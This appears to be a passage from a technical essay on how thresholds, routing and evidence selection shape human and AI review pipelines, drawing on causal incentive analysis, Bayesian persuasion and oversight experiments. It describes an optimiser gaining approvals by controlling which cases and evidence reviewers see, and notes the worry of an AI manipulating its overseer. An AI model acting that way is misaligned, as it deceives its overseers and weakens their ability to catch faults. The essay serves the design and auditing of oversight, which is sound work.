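Here pa is what the agent observes when it decides, and U is its utility. U(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects.

Suppose an automatic tuner can set a review threshold of 0.80 or 0.85 and scores higher when reviewers reject fewer cases. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 80% of faulty cases and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. They therefore reject an average of 77.5 cases a day at 0.80 and 52.5 at 0.85, so the tuner picks 0.85. If the tuner still picked 0.85 but reviewers received the queue that 0.80 would have produced, rejections would return to 77.5, so the tuner has an instrumental control incentive on selection. Its whole gain comes from selection, because the work is the same at both settings.

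Everitt and colleagues prove that one can check for such incentives using only the graph. A graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. When the utility depends on the verdict, every variable on the four paths above meets this condition. An optimiser rewarded according to the verdict may therefore have reason to control selection, evidence and presentation as well as quality, wherever its decision can affect them.

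"Admits" means only that at least one set of numbers consistent with the drawing would create the incentive, and the numbers in a particular pipeline may not. The criterion also doesn't show which way the incentive pushes. If the tuner scored better when reviewers rejected a smaller share of the cases they reviewed, it would prefer 0.80, where the share is 15.5%, to 0.85, where it is 17.5%. The incentive on selection would still exist, but it would push towards more review. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives, so a designer can't tell from the drawing whether a tuner would gain more from better work or from an easier queue.

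The criterion distinguishes an incentive from a side effect. An engineer who raises the threshold to save money has an incentive to control selection, because the number of reviews determines the cost. If the budget doesn't depend on verdicts, the engineer has no incentive to control them, even though raising the threshold changes them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes incentive from intention. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether controlling a variable would make a difference to an optimal policy. Both have the same graphical criteria, so the diagram can't show which one is present.

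Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a recommender system that maximises clicks. The posts it chooses can influence users' opinions, which in turn affect what they click on, so the system may get more clicks by making users more emotional and predictable. They note that the worry about an advanced AI system manipulating its human overseer has the same structure, with the overseer's behaviour in place of the user's opinion. They would remove the incentive by changing the objective so that it ignores the path through opinions.

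### Following influence through a language model

All of these drawings represent the language model as a box whose output may depend on any of its inputs. Researchers who apply information-flow control to AI agents aim to be more precise by attaching labels to data, which the system carries along as it processes the data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the labels record who may observe the data and which sources influenced it. Only the record of influence matters for indirect paths. *SPA* (2026) describes how an earlier system, FIDES, combines the labels of everything an agent has read and checks them before each tool call, such as sending an email or writing a file.

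It is hard to know which labels a language model's output should carry. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that, for now, the only option is to assume it carries the labels of every input. Before long everything carries every label, a problem known as label explosion. In a review pipeline, each case in the queue would have labels for the threshold, the weights and the prompt, which would only repeat what the matrix already shows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. These estimates would be more useful for oversight, where the size of an influence matters more than whether it exists.

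Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tool called NeuroTaint that reconstructs influence from an agent's logs after a run. It looks for three kinds:

- content that the agent copied or paraphrased into a later action;
- information that changed which action the agent took without appearing in it;
- content that the agent stored in memory and used in a later session.

When NeuroTaint finds no trace of the content itself, it removes the suspected source or replaces it with something neutral, then checks whether the agent would still have taken the action. On 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the three kinds of influence that their tool looks for, which probably widened the gap.

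A threshold's influence leaves no content behind, so this counterfactual question is the right one for a settings change. But NeuroTaint works backwards from an action the agent took, and when a router leaves a case out of review, there may be no such action. To trace such omissions, an operator would need the router to log each decision not to send a case to review, along with the score and the settings at the time.

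Other work tries to prove that an influence is absent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) defines a language for building AI agents and gives a computer-checked proof that programs in it satisfy a probabilistic form of noninterference, even when they generate their own code. On a benchmark of banking tasks, an agent built this way resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. A similar proof could in principle establish channel control for a review pipeline by showing that undeclared settings never affect what reviewers see. It could not rule out influence from a declared lever, because that influence is real.

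### What an analyst can and cannot enumerate

A well-known result in *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) seems to rule out this kind of analysis. The paper models a computer system as a table of who holds which rights to what, along with commands that can change the table. A configuration is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell where it was absent. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide safety for every configuration of every such system. In the proof, the commands make the table simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a particular right appears in a new cell exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could decide safety in every case could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible.

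The theorem concerns the spread of rights, so it doesn't apply when an engineer raises a review threshold, because nobody gains a right. It also doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system. The imitation needs commands that create a new subject for each new cell of the machine's memory. Harrison and colleagues show that the question is decidable when no command creates anything, although the computation may be impractically long. They also give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the analysis of how hard that case is and corrected the proof.

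Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the theorem to mean that safety is never decidable, and they cite at least three protection systems for which others have shown it to be decidable. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a system from the same year, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size.

A newer argument is about behaviour instead of rights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, argues that an agent with memory and repeated tool use can carry out any computation. Predicting whether it will take a given action is then equivalent to the halting problem, which no algorithm solves in general, and the survey concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. That conclusion is too strong for a deployed pipeline, which has limited memory and can stop a model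 after a set number of steps. More importantly, the analyst doesn't need to predict what the model will do. The search can assume the worst about the model and still finish, because the matrix above has 72 cells and each pass of the closure either adds an R to one of them or ends the search.

Because of that assumption, the matrix can rule out an effect but cannot confirm one. Miller and Shapiro describe the same trade-off for permissions, where a conservative bound can give either a reliable "no" or only a "maybe". If the finished matrix is complete and has no path from a lever to review, the lever cannot affect review. If there is a path, the effect may be large, negligible or impossible.

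These methods may not find every indirect path. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and Kemmerer says his method increases assurance without guaranteeing that it finds them all. A causal graph can also be incomplete, and a missing arrow can make it wrongly rule out an influence. People are most likely to miss paths that run through things they don't think of as data. A memoir on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes how one process passed typed words to another through their shared use of the machine. Its conclusion is that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

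Reviewers' time is such a resource. Suppose two products share a team that can review 500 cases a day, and an engineer on one product changes a routing weight so that 100 more of its cases rank near the top. Then 100 other cases have to wait, and some may belong to the other product, even though its settings haven't changed. The matrix above doesn't show this path because it has no row for reviewers' time.

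Other paths appear only when someone writes the code. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that security properties are often lost when a design is turned into a program. In Kemmerer's example, a list has no size limit in the design but has one in the software, so a program can send a signal by filling it. A review queue with a maximum length could similarly discard cases that reviewers were supposed to see under the design. The analyst therefore has to redo the matrix from the code, and again whenever someone adds a setting or connects an existing component to the pipeline.

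A larger matrix produces more harmless paths, and a team that has to check hundreds of them by hand may stop checking carefully. The team can shorten the list by starting with levers that change often or that an optimiser controls, but someone still needs to check the remaining paths when their levers start to change often or come under an optimiser's control.

Enumeration becomes much harder if the AI system may create new tools, queues or sub-agents while it runs. Each one can add a row or column missing from the design, much as the commands in Harrison and colleagues' proof keep adding subjects to the table. An operator can keep the matrix finite by fixing the components in advance, or by blocking each new one until someone has added it to the matrix and recomputed the closure.

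## Why a careful judge can still be moved by the choice of evidence

When an analyst finds that a setting can influence reviewers, telling them about it protects them less than one might expect. If they know that a retrieval threshold drops some passages, they can allow for the missing ones. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that whoever chooses the evidence can change a decision-maker's verdicts even if she knows how and why they chose it and reasons perfectly.

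The model has two parties, a Sender and a Receiver. The Sender chooses a test and cannot alter or hide its result. The Receiver sees which test was chosen and its result, then decides. In the main example, the Sender is a prosecutor who wants convictions, the Receiver is a judge who wants the right verdict, and the test is the prosecutor's investigation. The law requires the prosecutor to report what the investigation finds, but lets the prosecutor choose whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness.

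### A release review

The same numbers apply to a review of software changes before release. An engineer wants changes approved and chooses the test each one goes through. The reviewer considers approving an unsound change as bad as rejecting a sound one, so she approves a change when it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Both know that 30% of changes are sound.

Without a test, the reviewer rejects everything. With a perfect test, she approves 30%. The engineer gets more approvals from a test that passes every sound change and 3/7 of the unsound ones. By Bayes' rule:

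P(sound | pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 1/2

P(sound | fail) = 0

A pass is just enough for approval, and 60% of changes pass. For 1,000 changes:

| Test | Approved | Unsound changes approved | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The engineer's choice | 600 | 300 | 700 |

The reviewer knows that 3/7 of unsound changes pass the test, that the engineer chose that figure to win approvals, and that half of the changes she approves are unsound. She still can't do better with the evidence she has, because rejecting every change that passes would replace 300 wrong approvals with 300 wrong rejections. She is right 700 times, as often as if she had rejected every change without seeing the test results, so only the engineer benefits from the test.

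No test could push approvals above 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the reviewer's beliefs after the test must average to her belief before it, here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, and that this is the only limit on how a test can change her beliefs. If she approves only at a belief of b or more, the approved share times b cannot exceed 0.3, so the share is at most 0.3/b. A reviewer who requires a belief of at least 90% would approve at most a third of changes, or 333 in 1,000, and only 33 of those would be unsound.

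Faults are much rarer in many pipelines. In the earlier example, 99% of the 10,000 daily cases were sound. A reviewer who needed only an even chance that a case was sound would approve them all unseen, so the engineer would do best to show her nothing. If she required a 99.5% chance, the test that best served the engineer would let through about 50 of the day's 100 faulty cases.

The engineer gains because the reviewer's verdict switches from no to yes once the reviewer is confident enough that a change is sound. Suppose a judge instead reported the probability that each change was sound, and the engineer's reward rose in proportion to that probability. The average report would be 0.3 under any test, so the choice of test would not change the engineer's average reward. If someone then set a minimum score for release, the engineer would again have an incentive to choose the test strategically.

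### Disclosing a retrieval threshold

A retrieval threshold can serve as the engineer's test. Suppose the document store contains a warning about every unsound change and none about the sound ones. At the threshold the engineer chooses, the retriever finds the warning for 4/7 of the unsound changes and drops it for the rest. A case file without a warning counts as a pass. The reviewer may know the threshold and the share of warnings it drops, but she doesn't know which of the files without a warning should have had one. She approves them all, which is again 60% of the changes.

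A rule for choosing which cases reviewers see can have the same effect as the engineer's test. Suppose a batch of changes ships unless reviewers find a fault in the cases they receive. If a routing weight keeps the faults in 3/7 of unsound batches away from reviewers, those batches ship.

Disclosing the rule helps. If the reviewer wrongly believed that the retriever found every warning, the engineer could set the threshold high enough to drop them all, and the reviewer would approve 100% of changes, at least until she wondered why there were never any warnings. Knowing the rule lowers her approval rate to 60%, but it would fall to 30% only if she saw the missing warnings.

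Some engineers see influence that survives disclosure as an advantage. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), on traffic that mixes self-driving and human-driven cars, favours the Bayesian persuasion model because the Receiver knows the Sender's aims and rule "yet can still be influenced". Requiring more disclosure can also leave the Receiver worse off. In *False Positives and Transparency* (2022), Libgober models a test with several features and finds that the Receiver may prefer not to see some of them, even ones that add bias, because the Sender adjusts the test to what the Receiver can see.

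### When the result holds

The engineer has to commit to the rule before seeing its results. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, consider the same prosecutor but let him say whatever he likes after learning the truth. The judge then ignores him and always acquits. Configuration settings provide commitment with almost no extra effort, because the software applies the same threshold to every case. An engineer who picked the evidence by hand for each case would lose that commitment.

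The engineer's test also has to treat some unsound changes differently from others. Kamenica and Lin show that if the prosecutor could use only tests that always give the same result for guilty defendants and the same result for innocent ones, he would do best to reveal everything and accept a 30% conviction rate. A retrieval threshold is not random, but it can separate unsound changes by something irrelevant, such as whether the author of a warning happened to use the same words as the search. In their example, a school that benefits from committing to a grading policy prefers, apart from exceptional cases, to give different grades to students who are alike in every way that matters. An auditor could look for equally serious faults that produced different case files, although any imperfect retriever will produce some such cases.

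When the chooser can hide documents but not forge them, committing in advance to a rule for what to show can reduce what the reviewer learns. Without that commitment, a careful reviewer treats a missing document as a bad sign, so the chooser has reason to show it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) confirmed in laboratory experiments that commitment lowers the information conveyed in this case, though by less than theory predicts. When a pipeline selects passages by a fixed threshold, the reviewer can attribute any missing passage to the threshold rather than to deliberate hiding.

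The result also requires the chooser to have an interest in a particular verdict. An engineer who wanted correct verdicts would choose the perfect test. An engineer who raises a retrieval threshold only to make the system faster may remove the same warnings, but the model gives no reason to expect the change to favour approval. An automatic tuner rewarded for approvals does have such an interest, even without a theory of how reviewers reason.

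The result also assumes that the reviewer has no other evidence. In the example, a pass leaves her exactly undecided, and Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little more information would therefore help her. Suppose she can run a perfect check of her own, but finds it worthwhile only if it raises her chance of a right verdict by more than ten percentage points. She would then run the check rather than approve a change that is less than 90% likely to be sound. The engineer's best response is a test that makes a passing change 90% likely to be sound, which is just enough to stop her from checking. Unsound approvals then fall from 300 to 33 per 1,000 changes, even though she never runs the check.

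Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, prove a more general version, in which the Receiver can buy any amount of extra information but in equilibrium buys none. Having this option never hurts her when there are two possible states and two possible actions, but it can when there are more actions. If she reacts more strongly to evidence than the Sender would like, the Sender holds some back to prevent an extreme decision, and holds back more as extra information becomes cheaper for her. A reviewer who could halt an entire release might face this problem with an engineer who agrees that a change needs fixing but fears a halt.

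The threat of a check deters only someone who anticipates it when choosing what evidence to show. If a setting hides evidence by accident, the threat has no effect, and reviewers have to run the check. This is one reason to draw some cases for review independently and at random.

Competition between sources is less dependable. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) finds that competition tends to reveal more when every Sender can run any test, including tests whose results are correlated with those of rivals. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) allows for more limited tests and finds that the effect is ambiguous. Two teams that can only adjust the same retriever are limited in this way. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing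 verifiable information is costly, an extra Sender can leave the Receiver worse off. In a laboratory experiment reported in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, two rivals who disclosed in turn revealed more in total than a single Sender did. A second team rewarded for finding faults might therefore help, provided it can search for evidence that the first team's settings exclude.

### Selected samples that help the reviewer

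A biased selection of evidence can be more useful than a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with a sample of the same size containing the highest results from a larger set. Whether the selection helps an evaluator who knows about it depends on how the noise in the results is distributed.

Suppose a reviewer sees the score from one test run and has to decide whether a system is good or poor. Good systems score one point higher on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. She sets her cutoff so that she accepts 20% of poor systems. If she knows that the developer is showing her the best of ten runs, she raises the cutoff to keep that figure at 20%. The share of good systems she accepts is then:

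| Distribution of the noise | One random run | Best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (a bell curve) | 56% | 82% |
| Exponential (a fixed minimum and a long upper tail) | 54% | 46% |

With normal noise, the best score of ten runs varies less from one set of ten to the next than a single run's score does, so a good system is easier to distinguish from a bad one. With exponential noise, the most informative scores are those too low for a good system to produce. Selecting the best run removes most of them, and very high scores are no better evidence than moderately high ones. In either case, seeing all ten runs would be at least as informative as seeing only the best one.

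For a single observation, the 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* proves that accuracy always rises with the number of runs to choose from if log(−log F) is concave, and always falls if it is convex, where F is the noise's cumulative distribution function. Selection makes no difference for the Gumbel distribution, which lies on the boundary between the two cases. A developer then gains nothing from extra runs, because the reviewer discounts the result by just enough to offset the selection.

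Selection can even help a reviewer who doesn't know about it. If she was too inclined to reject, the inflated scores lead her to accept more systems, both good and poor, and the benefit of accepting more good ones may outweigh the harm from the poor ones. Uncertainty about how many runs the developer chose from usually hurts the reviewer, although the selected run may still be more informative than a random one. An auditor therefore can't assume that a selected sample is worse than a random one of the same size. But to use a selected sample properly, the reviewer needs to know how many results the developer chose from, and a case file may not include that number.

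### From the model to real reviewers

People often know how evidence was selected but fail to adjust for it. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them mainly numbers that agreed with their guess, and they had to understand this rule before they could start. Someone who guessed high and saw 110, 130, 130 and 150 could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100 and averaged about 70, so the best estimate was 110. Many participants would average only the visible numbers and answer 130. An on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut this neglect of missing evidence by about half, while more complex calculations increased it. This suggests that when a retrieval threshold drops passages, a note in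 the case file would help more than an entry in the documentation, but would not solve the problem.

Real decision-makers can also be harder to sway than the model predicts. Fréchette and colleagues describe two other laboratory tests of the model, in which Receivers who should have thought the two states equally likely chose the Sender's preferred action only about half the time, and their own results were consistent with this. The engineer could allow for this with a slightly stricter test. If it passed 2/7 of the unsound changes instead of 3/7, the reviewer would be 60% sure that a change that passed was sound, and half of all changes would still pass.

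Researchers have also had language models play the prosecutor and the judge. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor sometimes reports evidence of innocence and sometimes conceals it, and the judge ends up trusting every complaint. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) instructs the receiving model to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so its game is a poor guide to how a judge behaves without that instruction.

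The size of the effect in a real pipeline can't be worked out from the theory. The 60% figure assumes that 30% of changes are sound and that the reviewer approves a change when it is at least 50% likely to be sound. It is the highest approval rate the engineer can get from a reviewer who reasons correctly, and a reviewer who forgets about missing evidence may approve more. The engineer in the model can also choose any test, whereas a retrieval threshold offers a limited range of options, and a setting that hides warnings about unsound changes may also hide evidence in favour of sound ones. Measuring the effect requires showing reviewers or judges the same cases with and without the evidence that a setting removes, and counting how many verdicts change.

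## Experiments on which cases and which evidence reach the judge

Some researchers have studied selection and evidence assembly by varying settings that an operator could change, such as a confidence threshold or the order of a queue. Others have capped the number of reviews or removed all the evidence. The latter tests show that a step matters, but not how a particular threshold affects it.

### Fewer reviews of the same quality

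Arslan's simulated hospital triage separates coverage from judgement most clearly. Patients compete for scarce beds. The two patients in each pair have the same severity and story but differ in one attribute, such as nationality, religion or brand of phone. Arslan counts a pair as biased if its patients get different outcomes, although chance variation in the model's answers could also cause the difference. Four agents assess patients, three allocate beds and two audit the decisions, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The experiment had 192 episodes and 2,304 pairs. Half of the pairs went through this pipeline and half went to a single agent that checked its own work.

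Capping the auditors' reviews cut their coverage by about a third but barely changed how often they caught bias in the pairs they did review. Arslan had expected their judgement to get worse, based on research into human auditors under time pressure. But each review is a separate call to the model, so a longer queue doesn't rush or tire the auditor. A person with the same backlog might judge worse as well as review fewer pairs.

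Arslan then reran the 48 capped episodes with a different queue order. Auditors first saw decisions that ended in a denial or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. Coverage rose from 65.6% (21 of 32 biased pairs reviewed) to 91.7% (22 of 24), a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). The overall catch rate rose from 56.2% (18 of 32 caught) to 79.2% (19 of 24), which was not significant (p = 0.092). These counts are very small. The rerun also produced eight fewer biased pairs from the same generated cases, so something besides the queue order differed. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first is a sensible use of limited capacity, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much it helps.

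The single agent that audited its own decisions flagged well under 1% of them for breaking any of five policies. The separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy. Not every flag is a real fault, but the gap suggests that a new routing rule could also weaken review by sending cases to self-review instead of an independent auditor. Reported coverage would still be 100%, but the checks might find almost nothing.

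### Reviewers who get tired

The fatigue simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. The author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions at or above a threshold went to a reviewer. The experiment varies a real threshold on real scores, but the reviewer is a formula:

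r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 90th, and it stays there.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the best threshold | Dangerous actions missed at that threshold | Dangerous actions missed if everything goes to review |
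|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The misses include dangerous actions that never went to review. At every capacity, sending all actions to review was worse than sending about two thirds, because routine actions used up the attention that the dangerous ones needed. A threshold of 10 sends 88% of safe actions to the reviewer, and a threshold of 35 sends 26%. If 50 safe actions come before a dangerous one and the reviewer's capacity is 25, a reviewer at the lower threshold checks 44 actions first and then has about a 40% chance of missing the dangerous one. At the higher threshold, the reviewer checks 13 first and will catch the dangerous action if it reaches review.

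This result follows from the formula, as the paper acknowledges. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and nobody has fitted the rate of decline to people who approve agents' actions. What counts as dangerous is also open to dispute, since three versions of a language model, prompted to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, agreed only moderately on the labels (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, the simulation shows why an operator can't assume that lowering a review threshold is always safer.

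### The mix of cases

A routing change can affect people's judgement even if their workload stays the same. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner or need more evidence before they report a find.

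This prevalence effect complicates the example of 10,000 cases a day, which assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the faulty cases they see at either threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 increased the share of faulty cases in the queue from 14% to 16.7%, which might make reviewers slightly better at spotting them. But if the operator adds a random sample of 500 cases from the 9,500 that nobody reviews, only one or two will be faulty, and the share in the combined queue falls to about 7%. Reviewers would then have one or two more faults to find, but might miss more of those already in the queue.

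Wolfe and colleagues varied the frequency of targets directly, so the effect of a threshold can only be inferred from their experiment. The experiment also used pictures, and reading a loan file or a code change is a different task. The effect may not apply to a model that judges each case in a separate call, since it can't track how common faults are from one case to the next.

The strongest evidence from working professionals comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, one or two radiologists read each scan, depending on a risk score from software. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds later showed what screening had missed, including in scans that only one radiologist had read, and few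 oversight pipelines have such a check on the cases they let through.

Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Cancers between screening rounds were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload. Detection therefore did not fall with fewer readings, which is the outcome an operator hopes for when raising a review threshold. But every scan still had at least one human reader, whereas a case below a review threshold may have none. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of better evidence. It tested only one routing rule, with a fixed cutoff.

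### Scores that decide who gets reviewed

How well a threshold works depends on the scores it is applied to. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, changed the scores but kept the rule for setting the threshold. Conformal triage turns a risk score into a list of plausible outcomes for a patient. The method sets its threshold so that the list contains the true outcome for at least a chosen share of patients, here 90%. If the list contains only the good outcome, the system releases the patient without review. Otherwise, a person reviews the case.

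The data came from 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. The risk model was trained on a different group of patients, who had a higher death rate. To correct for this, the researchers shifted every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that the average matched the death rate in a pilot group of 31 patients. They set the threshold on another 31 and tested the system on the remaining 61, repeating this for 200 random splits.

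Before the correction, the system sent every patient to review. Afterwards it sent only 42.5%, and it released without review 39% of the patients who would die within two years. The share of lists containing the true outcome fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Researchers in this field call that share "coverage", but it doesn't measure how many cases people review.

The 90% figure does not reveal the loss because it is calculated over all patients, only 22.8% of whom died. If all the permitted errors occurred among the patients who died, the lists could leave out the true outcome for 0.10/0.228, or 44%, of them and still meet the target. An oversight pipeline in which 1% of cases are faulty has even less protection, since an overall error allowance of 10% would let it release every faulty case.

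Setting a separate threshold for each outcome cut wrongful releases to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of patients to review. At the 90% level, the method needs at least nine deaths in the group used to set the threshold, but groups of 31 patients contained seven on average. With fewer than nine, death remains a possible outcome for every patient, so no one can be released. Operators likewise can't set a safe threshold for a type of fault with very few confirmed cases.

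The correction is a good example of a permitted change because recalibrating a risk score looks like routine maintenance. But its effect depends heavily on the model. A second model, based on features of the patients' scans, sent 47.8% of patients to review both before and after the correction. The study is small and retrospective, and it measures only which patients would have gone to review, not the quality of the reviews.

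*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a threshold that decides which cases reach a stronger judge. JEV is a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, but no explanation. If its highest probability clears the threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise the case goes to GPT-6, a slower and much more expensive OpenAI model. With a threshold fixed in advance, 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

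The same procedure sent 25% of pairs to GPT-6 on RewardBench, which consists mostly of ordinary preferences between answers, and 65% on JudgeBench, which tests harder questions in knowledge, mathematics and code. The share of pairs that get strong review depends on the mix of cases as well as the threshold, so it can change a lot even if no one changes a setting.

The weakness is that errors the first judge makes confidently never reach the stronger judge. Depending on the benchmark, JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 in 12% to 21% of its errors on pairs. Confidence was also less reliable when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, so an output's wording can affect whether it reaches the stronger judge.

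Choosing the threshold from too little data is another risk. Picking the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled local cases carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it by a cautious lower estimate of accuracy cut that risk to about 5%. On two new sets of tasks, the cautious method sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but saved only a quarter of the cost.

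### Following the evidence to the verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of evidence assembly. The study used 293 claims for which human annotators had already identified the relevant evidence, and traced that evidence from the document store to the verdict. The judge, an open model with 9 billion parameters, received at most eight passages per claim and classified the claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence or impossible to settle with the information given.

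In the first condition, the store held only passages that the annotators had used, so almost any search would find them. The judge received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, even though the judge had all the evidence in 56 of those cases.

Automatic rules caused some of these errors after the judge had decided. Of the claims that the evidence settled, 33 ended as "not enough information" even though the judge had received all the evidence. The judge declined to decide 15 of them, and the rules overturned its decisions on the other 18. One rule required an extra check whenever a claim contained a reporting word such as "said". It also fired on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. This rule withdrew ten verdicts, seven of which were right. A team that saw only the final answers would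 probably conclude that the judge was overcautious.

In the second condition, the judge's evidence came from about 21 million Wikipedia passages or from large collections of archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points across the three datasets. The largest fall is hard to interpret, because there the annotators' short answers gave way to raw web pages and the size of the store changed at the same time. In the two Wikipedia datasets the evidence itself stayed the same and the researchers only added other passages around it:

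| Wikipedia claims | Small store | Full store |
|---|---|---|
| With evidence: complete evidence reached the judge | 127 of 128 | 109 of 128 |
| With evidence: right verdicts | 101 of 128 | 101 of 128 |
| Without enough evidence: right verdicts | 49 of 65 | 14 of 65 |

The number of right verdicts on claims with evidence didn't change, even though 18 of these claims lost some of their evidence. Other passages may have settled those claims, or the judge may have relied on its training. Accuracy fell almost entirely on claims that the annotators considered impossible to settle. In the small store, most of these had no passages on their subject. In the full store, the search found related pages, and the judge usually ruled the claim supported or refuted. Letting in loosely relevant passages can therefore do as much harm as dropping relevant ones. The researchers did not check whether the extra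 passages justified any of these verdicts, so some of the apparent errors may be gaps in the annotation.

Besides changing the store, the study varied the search method, which operators can also set. It did not vary a relevance threshold. On one Wikipedia dataset, a keyword search returned complete evidence for 43 of 66 claims, compared with 54 for a search that also matched by meaning. Accuracy over the whole dataset was 66% with keywords and 62% with the combined search, but a second run of the combined search also gave 66%, so the difference means little. An operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that a sixth of the claims lost part of their evidence under keyword search.

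None of the versions that gave the system more chances to search recovered the accuracy lost in the full stores. Some asked the model whether the evidence was sufficient, some planned a list of questions, and some let an agent run its own searches. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent made almost nine model calls per claim and was right on 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for a single search.

### Judging on missing evidence

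The same group removed the evidence altogether in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). They gave the judge 300 real-world claims, each with a packet of passages, usually eight. In one condition, the packet contained the annotators' evidence, padded with passages written for other claims. In the other, it contained only passages written for other claims, chosen because they shared words with the claim being judged. In this second condition, a judge that relies on its evidence should mostly answer that it doesn't have enough information.

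| Claims decided, of 300 | Evidence present | Evidence withheld | Withheld, verdict matched the annotators' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 9 billion parameters | 203 | 43 | 27 |
| Judge with 27 billion parameters | 146 | 21 | 17 |

Both judges usually noticed that the evidence was missing. When they gave a verdict anyway, it was often right, either because a passage happened to bear on the claim or because the model already knew the answer. The 43 and 21 are therefore counts of verdicts, right or wrong, that a reader of the case file could not have traced to the annotators' evidence, which was supposed to support them.

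The larger judge was less likely to decide a claim, with or without evidence. Without evidence, it decided only half as many claims as the smaller judge, which makes it appear safer. With evidence, it got 156 claims right, compared with 186 for the smaller judge. In one case, a passage confirmed that two men had received prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque, but did not name them. The smaller judge accepted the claim, while the larger one did not decide because the names were missing.

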